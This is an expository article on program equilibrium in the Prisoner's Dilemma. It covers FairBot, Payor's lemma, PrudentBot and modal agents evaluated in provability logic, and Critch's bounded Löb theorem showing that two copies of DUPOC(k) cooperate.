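Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects, holding fixed everything that the act doesn't cause. Suppose FairBot has found a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and now only has to print its action. Printing "defect" can't change what its opponent does on another computer. The opponent's cooperation is certain, so it seems FairBot should defect and get 4 points instead of 3.

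Critch replies to this objection that the hoped-for outcome, in which one player defects while the other cooperates, cannot occur against a FairBot. The recommended program searches for a proof that the opponent cooperates, but defects whether or not it finds one, so it always defects, just as DefectBot does. An opposing FairBot reads that code and, unless PA is inconsistent, finds no proof that the program will cooperate. The FairBot therefore defects, and both players get 1.

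The program that follows the causal advice therefore never reaches the situation where the advice was supposed to help, because there is no proof that a FairBot will cooperate with it. A program can find such a proof only if it would then go on to cooperate.

This reply doesn't require the printed action to influence the opponent backward in time. The opponent responds to the code, and the player fixed the code, including its last line, before the match began. A causal decision theorist choosing which program to submit can accept this, since that choice causes the opponent's behaviour. Against FairBot, submitting FairBot earns 3 and submitting the altered version earns 1. The theories disagree only if the program is assumed to make a fresh choice at the end, and a program that made one would have different code.

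Barasz and colleagues compare the game to Newcomb's problem. In that puzzle, a reliable predictor has put a large prize in a closed box only if it predicted that the player would leave a small prize in an open one. There too, taking the small prize seems to lose the player nothing once the boxes are in place, yet players who take it tend to find the closed box empty. The authors were inspired partly by decision theories that philosophers and others had proposed for such cases. They claim only that their theorems show a more advanced decision theory is possible, not that it is practical.

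The reply also applies only to opponents whose cooperation depends on FairBot's code. Against CooperateBot, a program that finds the proof and then defects does earn 4.

### Payor's lemma

Many people who can follow the Löb argument still find it unsatisfying, because its central step goes through a strange sentence that has nothing to do with the game. In 2023 Critch published a forum post with a proof that avoids this sentence, *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*. It uses a lemma due to James Payor:

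**If PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x.**

In a follow-up a month later, *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, Critch let x stand for "everyone in the group cooperates". The statement □x → x then says that if the group can verify that it will cooperate, it will. Critch calls this trustworthiness. The premise of the lemma says that the group will cooperate if it can verify that it is trustworthy in this sense. The proof has five steps after the premise:

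1. x → (□x → x). If x is true, then it is true whatever else holds.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by the first two provability conditions.
3. □x → x, from line 2 and the premise. So the group is trustworthy.
4. □(□x → x), from line 3 by the first condition. So the group is verifiably trustworthy.
5. x, from line 4 and the premise.

Critch used the lemma to prove cooperation among three programs, each with its own proof system containing PA. Let x be "everyone cooperates", and let □ mean "provable in all three systems". Each program cooperates exactly when its own system proves □x → x. Together, the three rules make x equivalent to □(□x → x), and x then follows from the lemma. By Critch's count, this takes about six lines of logic, compared with about 18 for an argument that begins by proving Löb's theorem.

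### A two-player version in terms of betrayal

With two players, the corresponding program cooperates exactly when PA proves that *if* there is a proof of its own cooperation, the opponent cooperates. In symbols, the first program's rule is

A is equivalent to □(□A → B).

*Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* states this rule more plainly. An opponent *betrays* a player if it defects even though there is a proof that the player cooperates. The new program cooperates exactly when PA proves that the opponent won't betray it.

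Now suppose that two such programs meet. A proof that the second cooperates is also a proof that it doesn't betray the first, since betrayal requires defection, so the first cooperates if such a proof exists. The first program therefore never defects against an opponent that provably cooperates, which means that it never betrays any opponent. PA can prove this from the program's code, and can prove the same about the second program. The first program cooperates because PA proves that the second never betrays any opponent, and the second cooperates for the same reason.

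*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026) gives a proof by contradiction that resembles a pair of nested simulations. The proof uses possible worlds, which here are imagined situations that obey PA's axioms. A statement is provable if it holds in every world one can imagine from the present one.

Suppose the first program defects. Then one can imagine a world in which it provably cooperates and the second program defects anyway. Because the second program defects there, one can imagine from that world a further world in which the first program defects although the second provably cooperates. But the first program *provably* cooperated in the earlier world, so it must cooperate in every world imagined from there, which contradicts its defection in the further world. This argument goes two worlds deep. By the post's count, the same kind of proof for the original FairBot goes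 four deep when it includes Löb's sentence.

Payor explained in the comments on Critch's first post that the idea was to look at the opponent's reasoning but assume that whenever the opponent checks whether the program cooperates, the answer is yes. This assumption stops the regress much as the chance of cooperating outright does in the ε-grounded FairBot, but it involves no randomness and never makes the program cooperate with a defector.

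If PA is consistent, it can't prove that there is no proof of the program's cooperation. One commenter worried that such a proof would make the program cooperate whatever the opponent did, because an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first part is false. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so a proof in PA that some statement is unprovable would also prove that PA is consistent, which a consistent PA can't do.

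### What the lemma changes

The new rule describes the same program as the old one. In the comments on *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, Payor showed that a program with his rule cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates:

1. A → □A. The program cooperates only because a certain proof exists, and by the third provability condition PA can verify that it exists.
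2. A → □□A, from line 1 by the third condition again.
3. A → □B. If A holds, PA proves □A → B by the program's rule, and it proves □A by line 2. Together these give a proof of B.
4. □B → A. A proof of B is also a proof of "if □A, then B", so the program cooperates.

Lines 3 and 4 together are FairBot's rule, so the new program is just as unexploitable as the old one. This argument doesn't need Löb's theorem, and neither does proving cooperation from the new definition. Showing that the original FairBot follows Payor's rule still requires the theorem.

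The lemma does require less of the notion of proof. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (2023) points out that the lemma's proof never uses the third provability condition, which line 4 of Löb's proof requires. This matters if programs have only strong evidence about each other, not proofs.

*Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* (2023) therefore replaces "x is provable" with "x has a probability above some fixed threshold". The second provability condition then fails. With a threshold of 0.85, for example, P and P → Q can each have a probability of 0.9 while Q has a probability of only 0.8. Löb's proof therefore no longer works, but Payor's does, because it needs only that Q is at least as probable as P whenever P → Q is a theorem, which is always true. LessWrong's *Payor's Lemma* page presents cooperation between uncertain programs as a possible outcome of this line of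 work, not as an established result.

Payor preferred the new approach for a different reason. He wanted programs that cooperate because they see that mutual cooperation is possible and choose it, and he didn't think the Löb argument was a good model of that. At least when proof length is unlimited, the two rules pick out the same program, so his preference can only be about which proof better describes the program's reasoning.

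*Is there only one FairBot?* (2026) adds that the definition in Slepnev's forum post, which differs in form from both of these, is also equivalent to FairBot's. It also asks whether every unexploitable program that cooperates with itself, and that considers only what its opponent does against it, must be equivalent to FairBot. A comment on the 2026 post gives a counterexample: a program that cooperates when PA proves that PA proves that the opponent cooperates. If PA is sound, this program makes the same move as FairBot whenever both respond to the same statement about an opponent. But PA can't prove that they always agree, so an opponent that searches for proofs may treat them differently.

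## PrudentBot and the calculation of outcomes between proof-based programs

FairBot earns 3 against CooperateBot, although it would earn 4 by defecting. PrudentBot, a second program from the 2014 paper by Barasz and colleagues, defects against CooperateBot to earn 4 and still cooperates with FairBot and with itself. The paper also gives a way to calculate, without searching for proofs, what two programs of this type will do against each other.

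### Is it a fault to cooperate with CooperateBot?

It can seem fair to cooperate with a program that cooperates with every opponent. The paper attributes this reaction to imagining a person behind the program, and gives the example of someone with a cold who would rather stay at home than infect other people. The virus has a "choice" too, because it could mutate and make its host ill enough to go to hospital, where it would have a small chance of causing a full outbreak. Cold viruses hardly ever do this. With suitable payoffs, the host is in a Prisoner's Dilemma with the virus, which acts as a CooperateBot. Cooperating would mean infecting friends to repay the virus for staying mild.

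The authors admit the example is facetious, but their serious point is that nothing in the world is labelled as a player or a mere object, so almost anything that doesn't respond to predictions of a person's behaviour could count as a CooperateBot in some Prisoner's Dilemma. A virus would be different if it could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly, because the host might then negotiate with it. And if the host cared about viruses as much as about friends, the payoffs would no longer form a Prisoner's Dilemma.

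The case against defecting rests on Oesterheld's hierarchy of programs, which starts with CooperateBot. Each later program cooperates exactly when its opponent cooperates with the program before it. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, so the next program defects against PrudentBot. PrudentBot then defects against that program too, and the defections continue up the hierarchy. A reader had raised much the same example in 2013, in the comments on the forum post announcing the paper by Barasz and colleagues.

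PrudentBot therefore earns 4 against CooperateBot and 1 against every later program, while FairBot earns 3 against them all. LaVictoire replied that he was content with this unless he expected the later programs to be more common than CooperateBots, which he thought of as occurring naturally. With the standard payoffs, FairBot does better if the later programs are more than half as common as CooperateBots, because PrudentBot earns 2 points less than FairBot against each later program and only 1 point more against each CooperateBot.

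### How PrudentBot works

```
PrudentBot(opponent):
    if PA proves that opponent(this program) = cooperate
       and PA+1 proves that opponent(DefectBot) = defect: cooperate
    otherwise: defect
```

PrudentBot adds a condition to FairBot's rule. An opponent that cooperates even with DefectBot is giving its cooperation away, so PrudentBot defects against it.

The added condition uses PA+1 because FairBot defects against DefectBot only when its proof search fails, which PA+1 can prove and PA can't.

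If PrudentBot used PA for both conditions, it would find no proof that FairBot defects against DefectBot, so it would defect against FairBot. It would also defect against itself, because PrudentBot, like FairBot, defects against DefectBot only when a proof search fails. As *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* points out, programs with limited proof lengths have no stronger theory to use and can only raise the limit.

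PrudentBot's actions against the other programs follow in four steps:

1. **DefectBot.** PA proves that DefectBot defects. PA+1 can therefore prove that PA contains no proof of the opposite, and hence that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot.
2. **CooperateBot.** PA+1 proves that CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot. If PA+1 is consistent, it doesn't also prove that CooperateBot defects, so PrudentBot's added condition fails and it defects.
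3. **FairBot.** PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot, and PA can verify that this proof exists. PA can therefore show that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot exactly when PA proves that FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot. FairBot follows the same rule towards PrudentBot, so the argument for two FairBots applies and both programs cooperate.
4. **PrudentBot.** By step 1, PrudentBot meets its own added condition. Each copy therefore cooperates exactly when PA proves that the other does, and by Löb's theorem both cooperate.

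Like FairBot, PrudentBot is unexploitable if PA is sound, because it cooperates only if it proves that its opponent will. Any pairing of FairBots and PrudentBots is therefore a program equilibrium in which each player gets 3.

*Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma*, a forum post, notes that the pairing of FairBot and PrudentBot is also a *strong* equilibrium, meaning that the two players can't both gain by changing programs together. This depends on the payoffs. In the post's variant, mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 10. Two PrudentBots are still in equilibrium with these payoffs, but not a strong one, because the players could average 5 each by letting chance decide which of them exploits the other.

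### Choosing stronger theories

The added condition can use a much stronger theory than PA+1. PA+2 is PA+1 with the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, PA+3 adds the consistency of PA+2, and so on. A stronger theory can prove defection against DefectBot for more opponents, so the program can cooperate with more of them. The program remains unexploitable because it still cooperates only if it finds a proof in PA that the opponent will cooperate.

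LaVictoire explained in the comments that two PrudentBots that use different theories cooperate only if the theory each one uses for its DefectBot condition can prove the consistency of the theory the other uses to prove cooperation. A PrudentBot that uses PA and PA+1 therefore fails to cooperate with one that uses PA+1 and PA+2, because PA+1 can't prove its own consistency. LaVictoire said he would probably submit a version that uses PA to prove cooperation and a theory far up the sequence for the DefectBot condition. With PA+100, for example, it would cooperate with the standard PrudentBot and with one that uses PA+99 and PA+1000.

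### Modal agents

FairBot and PrudentBot are both *modal agents*. A modal agent acts only on what is provable about its opponent's actions, either against the agent itself or against simpler modal agents. A short formula describes its rule completely.

In these formulas, X(Y) means "X cooperates with Y", ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and ↔ means "exactly when". The symbol ⊥ is a false statement such as 0 = 1, so □⊥ means that PA is inconsistent. PA+1 proves a statement P exactly when PA proves ¬□⊥ → P, which is how a formula about PA can describe a search in PA+1. The four programs have these rules:

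- CooperateBot(X) is always true.
- DefectBot(X) is always false.
- FairBot(X) ↔ □X(FairBot).
- PrudentBot(X) ↔ □X(PrudentBot) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DefectBot)).

Every mention of an action in the rule must be inside a box. An agent may respond to a proof that its opponent cooperates, but not to the cooperation itself. This excludes the plain simulator's rule, "cooperate exactly when the opponent cooperates".

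An agent has *rank* 0 if its rule refers only to its own match. Otherwise, its rank must be higher than the rank of every agent its rule refers to. FairBot has rank 0, and PrudentBot has rank 1 because its rule refers to how its opponent plays against DefectBot. Ranks prevent circular definitions, in which two agents are each defined by what opponents do against the other.

The logic of these formulas is called Gödel–Löb provability logic, or GL. It consists of ordinary logic for "and", "or", "not" and "if", together with two axioms about the box:

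- □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q), which is the second provability condition.
- □(□P → P) → □P, which is Löb's theorem written as a single formula.

GL also has a rule that if P is a theorem, so is □P. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL captures everything PA can prove in general about its own provability. A formula is a theorem of GL exactly when PA proves every statement obtained by replacing its letters with sentences of arithmetic. GL can express much less than PA because it has no way to write "for every number". But a computer can always decide whether a formula is a theorem of GL, which is impossible for PA.

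### Calculating an outcome level by level

We can find out what two modal agents do by using their formulas to calculate their actions at levels 0, 1, 2 and so on. A boxed statement □P is true at a level if P is true at all *lower* levels.

There are no levels below level 0, so every boxed statement is true there, even □⊥. Level 0 represents an imaginary situation in which PA is inconsistent and proves everything. At level 1, □⊥ is false because ⊥ is false at level 0, so PA is consistent, but PA+1 is not. At level 2, PA+1 is consistent but PA+2 is not, and so on.

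The calculation is not circular, because every mention of an action is inside a box. The actions at level 5, for example, depend only on levels 0 to 4. Since □⊥ is true only at level 0, a conclusion proved in PA+1 only has to hold from level 1 upwards. PrudentBot's added condition therefore does not depend on what its opponent does against DefectBot at level 0.

Take FairBot against DefectBot:

1. At level 0, "PA proves that DefectBot cooperates" is true because every boxed statement is, so FairBot cooperates.
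2. At level 1, it is false because DefectBot defected at level 0, so FairBot defects.
3. At every later level, DefectBot's defection at level 0 still makes it false, so FairBot keeps defecting.

PrudentBot takes one level longer to settle against CooperateBot. CooperateBot cooperates at every level, so PrudentBot's first condition always holds, and only its added condition matters:

1. At level 0, the added condition is true, so PrudentBot cooperates.
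2. At level 1, the only lower level is level 0, which the condition ignores. It is still true, and PrudentBot cooperates.
3. At level 2, the condition takes level 1 into account. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot there, so the condition is false and PrudentBot defects.
4. At all later levels, level 1 still makes the condition false, so PrudentBot keeps defecting.

The action that persists is what the agent actually does. FairBot therefore defects against DefectBot, and PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot.

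The formulas that these matches reduce to show why. Arbital's *Modal combat* shows that "FairBot cooperates with DefectBot" is equivalent to □⊥. "PrudentBot cooperates with CooperateBot" is equivalent to □□⊥, which means that PA proves its own inconsistency. The outcome of every match between modal agents likewise reduces to a formula that contains only ⊥, boxes and connectives such as "and" and "not". A chain of n boxes in front of ⊥ is true at levels 0 to n − 1 and false from level n on. If PA is sound, all such chains are false in reality, so the real outcome matches the outcome at the levels where every chain in the formula is false.

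The calculation always settles on an outcome. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* points out that a boxed statement can change only once as the levels rise, from true to false, because if the statement inside the box fails at one level, the boxed statement is false at every higher level. Each agent's formula contains finitely many boxes, so its action can change only finitely often. The calculation can stop once all its boxed statements have the same values at two successive levels, because nothing changes after that.

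The levels also show which theory can prove an outcome. PA proves that a program takes an action if the program does so at every level, and PA+n proves it if the program does so from level n on. PA+1 therefore proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot, but proving that PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot requires PA+2.

The table gives the first program's action in several matches. "PA-only PrudentBot" is the version that uses PA for both conditions.

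| Match | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against DefectBot | cooperates | defects | defects | defects |
| PrudentBot against DefectBot | cooperates | defects | defects | defects |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | cooperates | cooperates | defects | defects |
| FairBot against FairBot | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
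| PA-only PrudentBot against FairBot | cooperates | defects | defects | defects |
| FairBot against PA-only PrudentBot | cooperates | cooperates | defects | defects |

Two FairBots cooperate at level 0, where every boxed statement is true. At each later level, both have cooperated at all the levels below, so both cooperate again, and mutual cooperation holds at every level. Löb's theorem works like induction here.

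The PA-only version fails because its check includes level 0, where FairBot cooperates with DefectBot. This version therefore defects from level 1 onward, and FairBot stops cooperating with it at level 2.

### The outcomes among four programs

The next table gives the payoff to the program named at the left of each row.

| | against CooperateBot | against DefectBot | against FairBot | against PrudentBot |
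|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

PrudentBot has the highest payoff in every column, sometimes jointly. Arbital's claim that it dominates FairBot is true for these four opponents but not in general. One exception is a FairBot variant, described in a comment on *Is there only one FairBot?*, that cooperates when PA proves that PA proves that the opponent cooperates. Against DefectBot, the variant cooperates at levels 0 and 1. PrudentBot's added condition ignores only level 0, so PrudentBot defects against the variant and both get 1. FairBot cooperates with the variant and both get 3. A PrudentBot that used PA+2 for its added condition would also ignore level 1 and cooperate with the variant.

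Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff wrote a program that calculates the outcome between any two reasonably simple modal agents, and the authors used it to check the paper's results. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) describes it as an efficient Haskell program. In the worst case, calculations in GL can become very slow as formulas grow, but the formulas for agents like these are short.

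The program also helped the authors find PrudentBot. LaVictoire had earlier described a modal agent called Masquerade, which did almost everything they wanted but didn't cooperate with the original FairBot. They found nothing better until they had the program. In 2026, A. M. Berns formalised modal agents in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

### What a modal agent can distinguish

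The level-by-level calculation uses only the agents' formulas, and Barasz and colleagues prove that these alone determine what two modal agents do against each other. The programming language and the arrangement of the code make no difference. The proof relies on two theorems about GL. If a statement refers to itself only inside boxes, it is equivalent to some formula that doesn't refer to itself, and all such formulas are equivalent to one another. The rules of two modal agents therefore always have exactly one solution, unlike those of two plain simulators.

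A modal agent also treats two opponents alike if PA proves that they act alike against everyone. This is because the agent's formula refers to an opponent only through its actions, and provably equivalent actions can replace each other even inside a box. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it cooperates with an exact copy of itself but not with a rewritten copy that provably acts the same.

PA has to *prove* that the opponents act alike. For example, FairBot and the variant that PrudentBot defects against both defect against DefectBot, but PA+1 can prove this only of FairBot, so PrudentBot treats them differently.

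PrudentBot's rule would be simpler if it didn't refer to DefectBot. But the authors prove that no agent of rank 0 can do the same job. If PA proves that a rank-0 agent X cooperates with FairBot, it also proves that X cooperates with CooperateBot:

1. Suppose PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. PA can then verify that this proof exists.
2. FairBot cooperates whenever such a proof exists, so PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with X.
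3. PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates with X too, so the only thing X considers, the opponent's action against X itself, is provably the same in both matches.
4. X therefore acts the same way in both, and cooperates with CooperateBot.

The starting assumption is necessary for mutual cooperation, because FairBot cooperates with X only if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. To get both FairBot's cooperation and the extra point from defecting against CooperateBot, an agent must therefore consider how its opponent would act against another program.

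The forum post *Yet More Modal Combat* tries to avoid this with an agent that considers only its own match and uses two proof systems, one weak and one strong. The agent defects against CooperateBot because even the weak system can prove that CooperateBot cooperates, but it cooperates with itself and with some FairBots, whose cooperation is harder to prove. The post suggests using Robinson arithmetic, which has no induction, as the weak system, or using a short and a long search in the same theory. The theorem doesn't cover these versions, because every box in a modal agent's formula refers to PA with no limit on proof length.

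### Why no modal agent is best

No program can do as well as possible against every opponent, because for any program X, there is an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with everyone else. Barasz and colleagues found three obstacles to optimal play even among modal agents, which can't punish an opponent for its text.

**TrollBot** cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates with DefectBot. It cooperates with CooperateBot but defects against FairBot and PrudentBot, because they defect against DefectBot. It also defects against itself. TrollBot therefore punishes agents for a sensible choice in a different match, and other modal agents can punish any other choice in the same way. If two modal agents act differently against some modal agent, there is a third that cooperates with the first and defects against the second, and another that does the reverse, so neither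 of the two is better against every opponent.

**JustBot** cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates with FairBot, regardless of what the opponent does against JustBot itself. A program could therefore earn 4 against JustBot by recognising FairBot's text, cooperating with FairBot and defecting against every other program. But FairBot cooperates under the same condition as JustBot, so PA can prove that the two act alike against every opponent, and a modal agent must treat them the same way. PrudentBot cooperates with both and earns 3 from each, although the best action against JustBot would be to defect.

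**WaitFairBot** is a family of agents, one for each number K. Its members defect at levels 0 to K whatever the opponent does. At each later level, they cooperate if the opponent has cooperated at every level from K up to the one before. The authors state that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot when K is large enough. They left out the proof because it had grown too long, but the levels give a short argument:

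1. A modal agent X that defects against DefectBot does so at every level from some level n on.
2. Choose a K that is at least n. Below level K, WaitFairBot defects against everyone, exactly as DefectBot does.
3. X's action at level K depends only on lower levels, so it is the same as against DefectBot, and X defects.
4. WaitFairBot needs X to cooperate at level K. Since X doesn't, WaitFairBot defects at every later level too.

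An agent that uses a strong enough theory can cooperate with any particular WaitFairBot. For example, a FairBot that uses PA+1 ignores level 0, so it cooperates with the WaitFairBot for K = 0. Each stronger theory lets the agent ignore one more level. But every modal agent has a fixed limit, and some WaitFairBot waits beyond it.

Modal agents face an even worse problem in some other games, such as matching pennies, where each player chooses heads or tails and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* proves that for any finite set of modal agents one player might submit, the other has a modal agent that beats them all. At each level, this agent plays what would have won at the previous level, and it stops adjusting once every opponent in the set has settled. The game between modal agents therefore has no equilibrium,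 even if the players pick their agents at random. The post restores an equilibrium by letting the agents themselves randomise.

Barasz and colleagues still considered PrudentBot "good enough" against the modal agents one might expect to meet. They thought one was likely to meet programs that ignore predictions, such as CooperateBot, and programs that respond to them, such as FairBot, but unlikely to meet TrollBot or JustBot. They didn't know how to state this distinction formally.

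They also suggested looking beyond modal agents, to programs whose rules can refer to all possible opponents. One example would cooperate if it could prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent is unexploitable. Such rules might remove these obstacles, but LaVictoire warned that they could introduce new ones and would make proofs more complicated. A commenter on Arbital's page later concluded that modal agents probably have no very useful form of optimality. The commenter had turned to logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them.

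## Proof search with a length limit: Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem

The rules of FairBot and PrudentBot refer to every PA proof, however long, so no computer can follow them in full. When the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced a version with finite limits, it acknowledged that some readers had doubted whether all the earlier results would carry over to finite computations. The main result does carry over. Critch proved, first in a 2016 preprint and then in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb’s Theorem* (2019), that programs with a limit on proof length can cooperate for much the same reason as FairBot. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch concluded that infinite computing resources "are not to blame for the weirdness".

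### Why nobody can run FairBot

FairBot has to defect when no proof of cooperation exists, but no program can always tell whether one exists. A program that could decide whether PA proves any given statement could also decide whether any given program ever stops, by checking whether PA proves that it stops. This is the halting problem, which no program can solve. The check would work because if a program stops, PA can prove this by verifying its run step by step. If it never stops, PA doesn't prove that it does, provided PA is sound.

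Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a program existed, we could write a second program that runs the first to predict whether the second will stop, and then does the opposite of the prediction.

### DUPOC(k)

The remedy is to search only proofs of up to k characters. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call the resulting program DUPOC(k), for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

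```
DUPOC(k)(opponent):
    for each text of at most k characters:
        if it is a proof that opponent(this program) = cooperate:
            cooperate
    defect
```

The limit is on characters because a line of a proof can be any length. There are only finitely many texts of at most k characters, so DUPOC(k) halts against every opponent, even one that runs forever. Like FairBot, it is unexploitable if its proof system is sound.

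DUPOC(10) defects even against CooperateBot, because the statement it needs to prove is itself longer than ten characters. Critch and colleagues estimate that a complete proof that DefectBot defects should fit within a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages. A proof that CooperateBot cooperates should be no longer, so DUPOC(1,000,000,000) would cooperate with CooperateBot.

### What people expect two copies to do

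Over several talks, Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what DUPOC(k) does against itself. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% expected the search to end without finding a proof and the program to defect. In the 2016 preprint, Critch reported asking dozens of people, none of whom reached the right answer by a valid argument.

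Most of them had in mind a regress like the one that seems to stop two FairBots from cooperating. The length limit strengthens this worry, since it is hard to see how a proof of at most k characters could contain an endless series of proofs about proofs.

DUPOC(k) considers only what its opponent does against DUPOC(k), so we can't settle the outcome by looking for a pattern in smaller limits, the way one might work backwards through a repeated game. Only one outcome is possible, because the program is deterministic and always halts.

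In fact, two copies of DUPOC(k) cooperate whenever k is large enough.

### The theorem

Let S be the proof system that the programs use. It contains PA and can handle proofs reasonably efficiently, in a sense explained below. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, such as "DUPOC(k) cooperates with DUPOC(k)", and let f(k) be a limit on proof length that increases with k. Critch's parametric bounded Löb theorem is as follows:

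**Suppose S proves that, for all k above some number, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. If f(k) grows fast enough compared with log k, then S proves that p(k) is true for all k above some (possibly larger) number.**

Löb's original theorem is about a single statement and puts no limit on proof length. Critch's version covers a family of statements, one for each k, and a single proof in S proves all of them for every k above some threshold.

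The theorem fails without the condition on f. Let p(k) be the false statement "k is not equal to k", and let f(k) be the number of digits in k. A proof is at least as long as the statement it proves, and this statement contains k twice, so p(k) has no proof of at most f(k) characters. S can prove this by counting characters. The theorem's first condition therefore holds, because an "if … then" statement is true when its first part is false. But p(k) is false for every k, so a sound system can't prove it.

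Critch and colleagues' condition, that f(k) exceeds *some* multiple of log k, is therefore not enough. The proof works if f(k) eventually exceeds *every* multiple of log k and checking a proof takes a number of characters proportional to its length. DUPOC(k) easily satisfies the growth condition because its limit is k.

### Keeping proofs short

The proof of the theorem depends on four facts about what S can write down and how many characters it takes.

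**Numbers.** In the basic notation of PA, the number 3 is s(s(s(0))), and writing k takes more than k characters. Any statement about DUPOC(k) that writes out k would then be too long for DUPOC(k) to prove. S therefore needs a shorter notation, such as binary, in which k takes about log₂ k digits (20 for a million, 30 for a billion).

**Abbreviations.** A proof may introduce a short name for a long expression. If each of ten definitions uses the previous one twice, writing out the last definition in full takes 1,024 copies of the original expression. Abbreviations make proof lengths easier to control, but they aren't essential, since *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* proves a version of the theorem for a system without them.

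Given a proof of n characters, S must be able to prove that this proof exists. The second proof is usually longer because it includes a check of each step of the first. A *proof expansion function* e(n) gives an upper limit on the second proof's length, and S must also be able to prove that this limit always holds. Critch and colleagues assume that e(n) is a constant times n, while Critch's original theorem allows e(n) to grow faster if f grows fast enough to compensate.

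**Statements that refer to themselves.** The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L that means "if this sentence is provable, then C". The bounded version needs a formula L(k) that does this for every k at once, with its own length limit g(k):

L(k) means "if L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)".

The *parametric diagonal lemma* supplies such a formula. Let F(x, k) mean "if the sentence we get by putting the numbers x and k into formula number x has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)". Let a be the code number of F, and let L(k) be F(a, k). Putting a and k into formula number a gives F(a, k), which is L(k) itself, so L(k) is equivalent to "if L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)". S can prove this equivalence once for all k, so using it for a particular k adds little more to a proof than the characters needed to write k.

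### Where a simple length limit fails

We might try to repeat Löb's proof with "provable in at most k characters" in place of "provable". Löb's proof produces a proof of C by combining a proof of L with a second proof, which shows that the first one exists.

If the proof of L has k characters, the resulting proof of C has more than k, because it contains the proof of L, the check of that proof and the steps that join them. But the assumption covers only proofs of C with at most k characters, so we can't conclude that C is true.

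Critch solves this by using a smaller limit, g(k), for L(k) than for p(k). g(k) must be small enough for the check and the joining steps to fit within f(k), but large enough for L(k) to have a proof within g(k). Because k appears in L(k), g(k) has to grow at least in proportion to log k. If f(k) grows fast enough, some g(k) meets both requirements.

### The proof in steps

Here c is a constant large enough to cover the length added by putting k into a proof and joining proofs together. Steps 1 to 5 take place inside S.

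1. Suppose that L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters.
2. By the definition of L(k), we can extend this to a proof of "if L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)". This adds at most c log k characters.
3. We can also prove that L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, by checking the proof from step 1. This takes at most e(g(k)) characters.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give a proof of p(k). Its length is at most h(k) = g(k) + e(g(k)) + c log k, with a larger c if necessary to cover the joining.
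5. When k is large enough, h(k) is at most f(k). The theorem's assumption then applies, so p(k) is true.
6. S has now proved, for all large k, that if L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k) is true. But this is what L(k) means, so S has proved L(k) for all large k.
7. The proof in step 6 is an actual text with some fixed length N. Putting a particular k into it gives a proof of L(k) with at most N + c log k characters. When k is large enough, this is at most g(k), and S can prove that too.
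8. So L(k) does have a proof of at most g(k) characters. By step 6, p(k) is true for all large k, and S has proved it.

The proof avoids the regress of nested proofs because it refers to only one proof of L(k), and step 7 shows that this proof exists.

Step 5 is part of a proof in S, so the claim that h(k) is smaller than f(k) for large k must be provable in S, not just true. Proving it is easy when f(k) is k. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists an "internal domination" condition, apparently this one, among the things to establish for a specific system.

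As an example with invented numbers, suppose N is 5,000, each use of k takes 100 characters per binary digit, checking a proof takes ten times its length, and f(k) = k.

| | k = 50,000 | k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Binary digits of k | 16 | 20 |
| Proof of L(k), which sets g(k) | 6,600 | 7,000 |
| Check of that proof | 66,000 | 70,000 |
| Joining steps | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| Resulting proof of p(k), or h(k) | 74,200 | 79,000 |
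| Limit f(k) | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |

The proof of p(k) is too long at k = 50,000, so step 5 fails, but it fits easily at k = 1,000,000. Multiplying the limit by 20 adds only 4,800 characters to the proof, because only the number of digits in k changes. With these numbers, the argument works from about k = 75,400 onward.

### Two copies of DUPOC(k)

To apply the theorem, let p(k) be "DUPOC(k) cooperates with DUPOC(k)" and let f(k) = k. Against itself, DUPOC(k) searches all texts of at most k characters and cooperates if it finds a proof of p(k). S can therefore prove that if p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then p(k) is true.

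By the theorem, S proves p(k) for all k above some number. That proof has a fixed length, and substituting a particular k adds only a multiple of log k characters. For large k, the resulting proof of p(k) is shorter than k characters, so DUPOC(k) and its copy each find a proof and cooperate.

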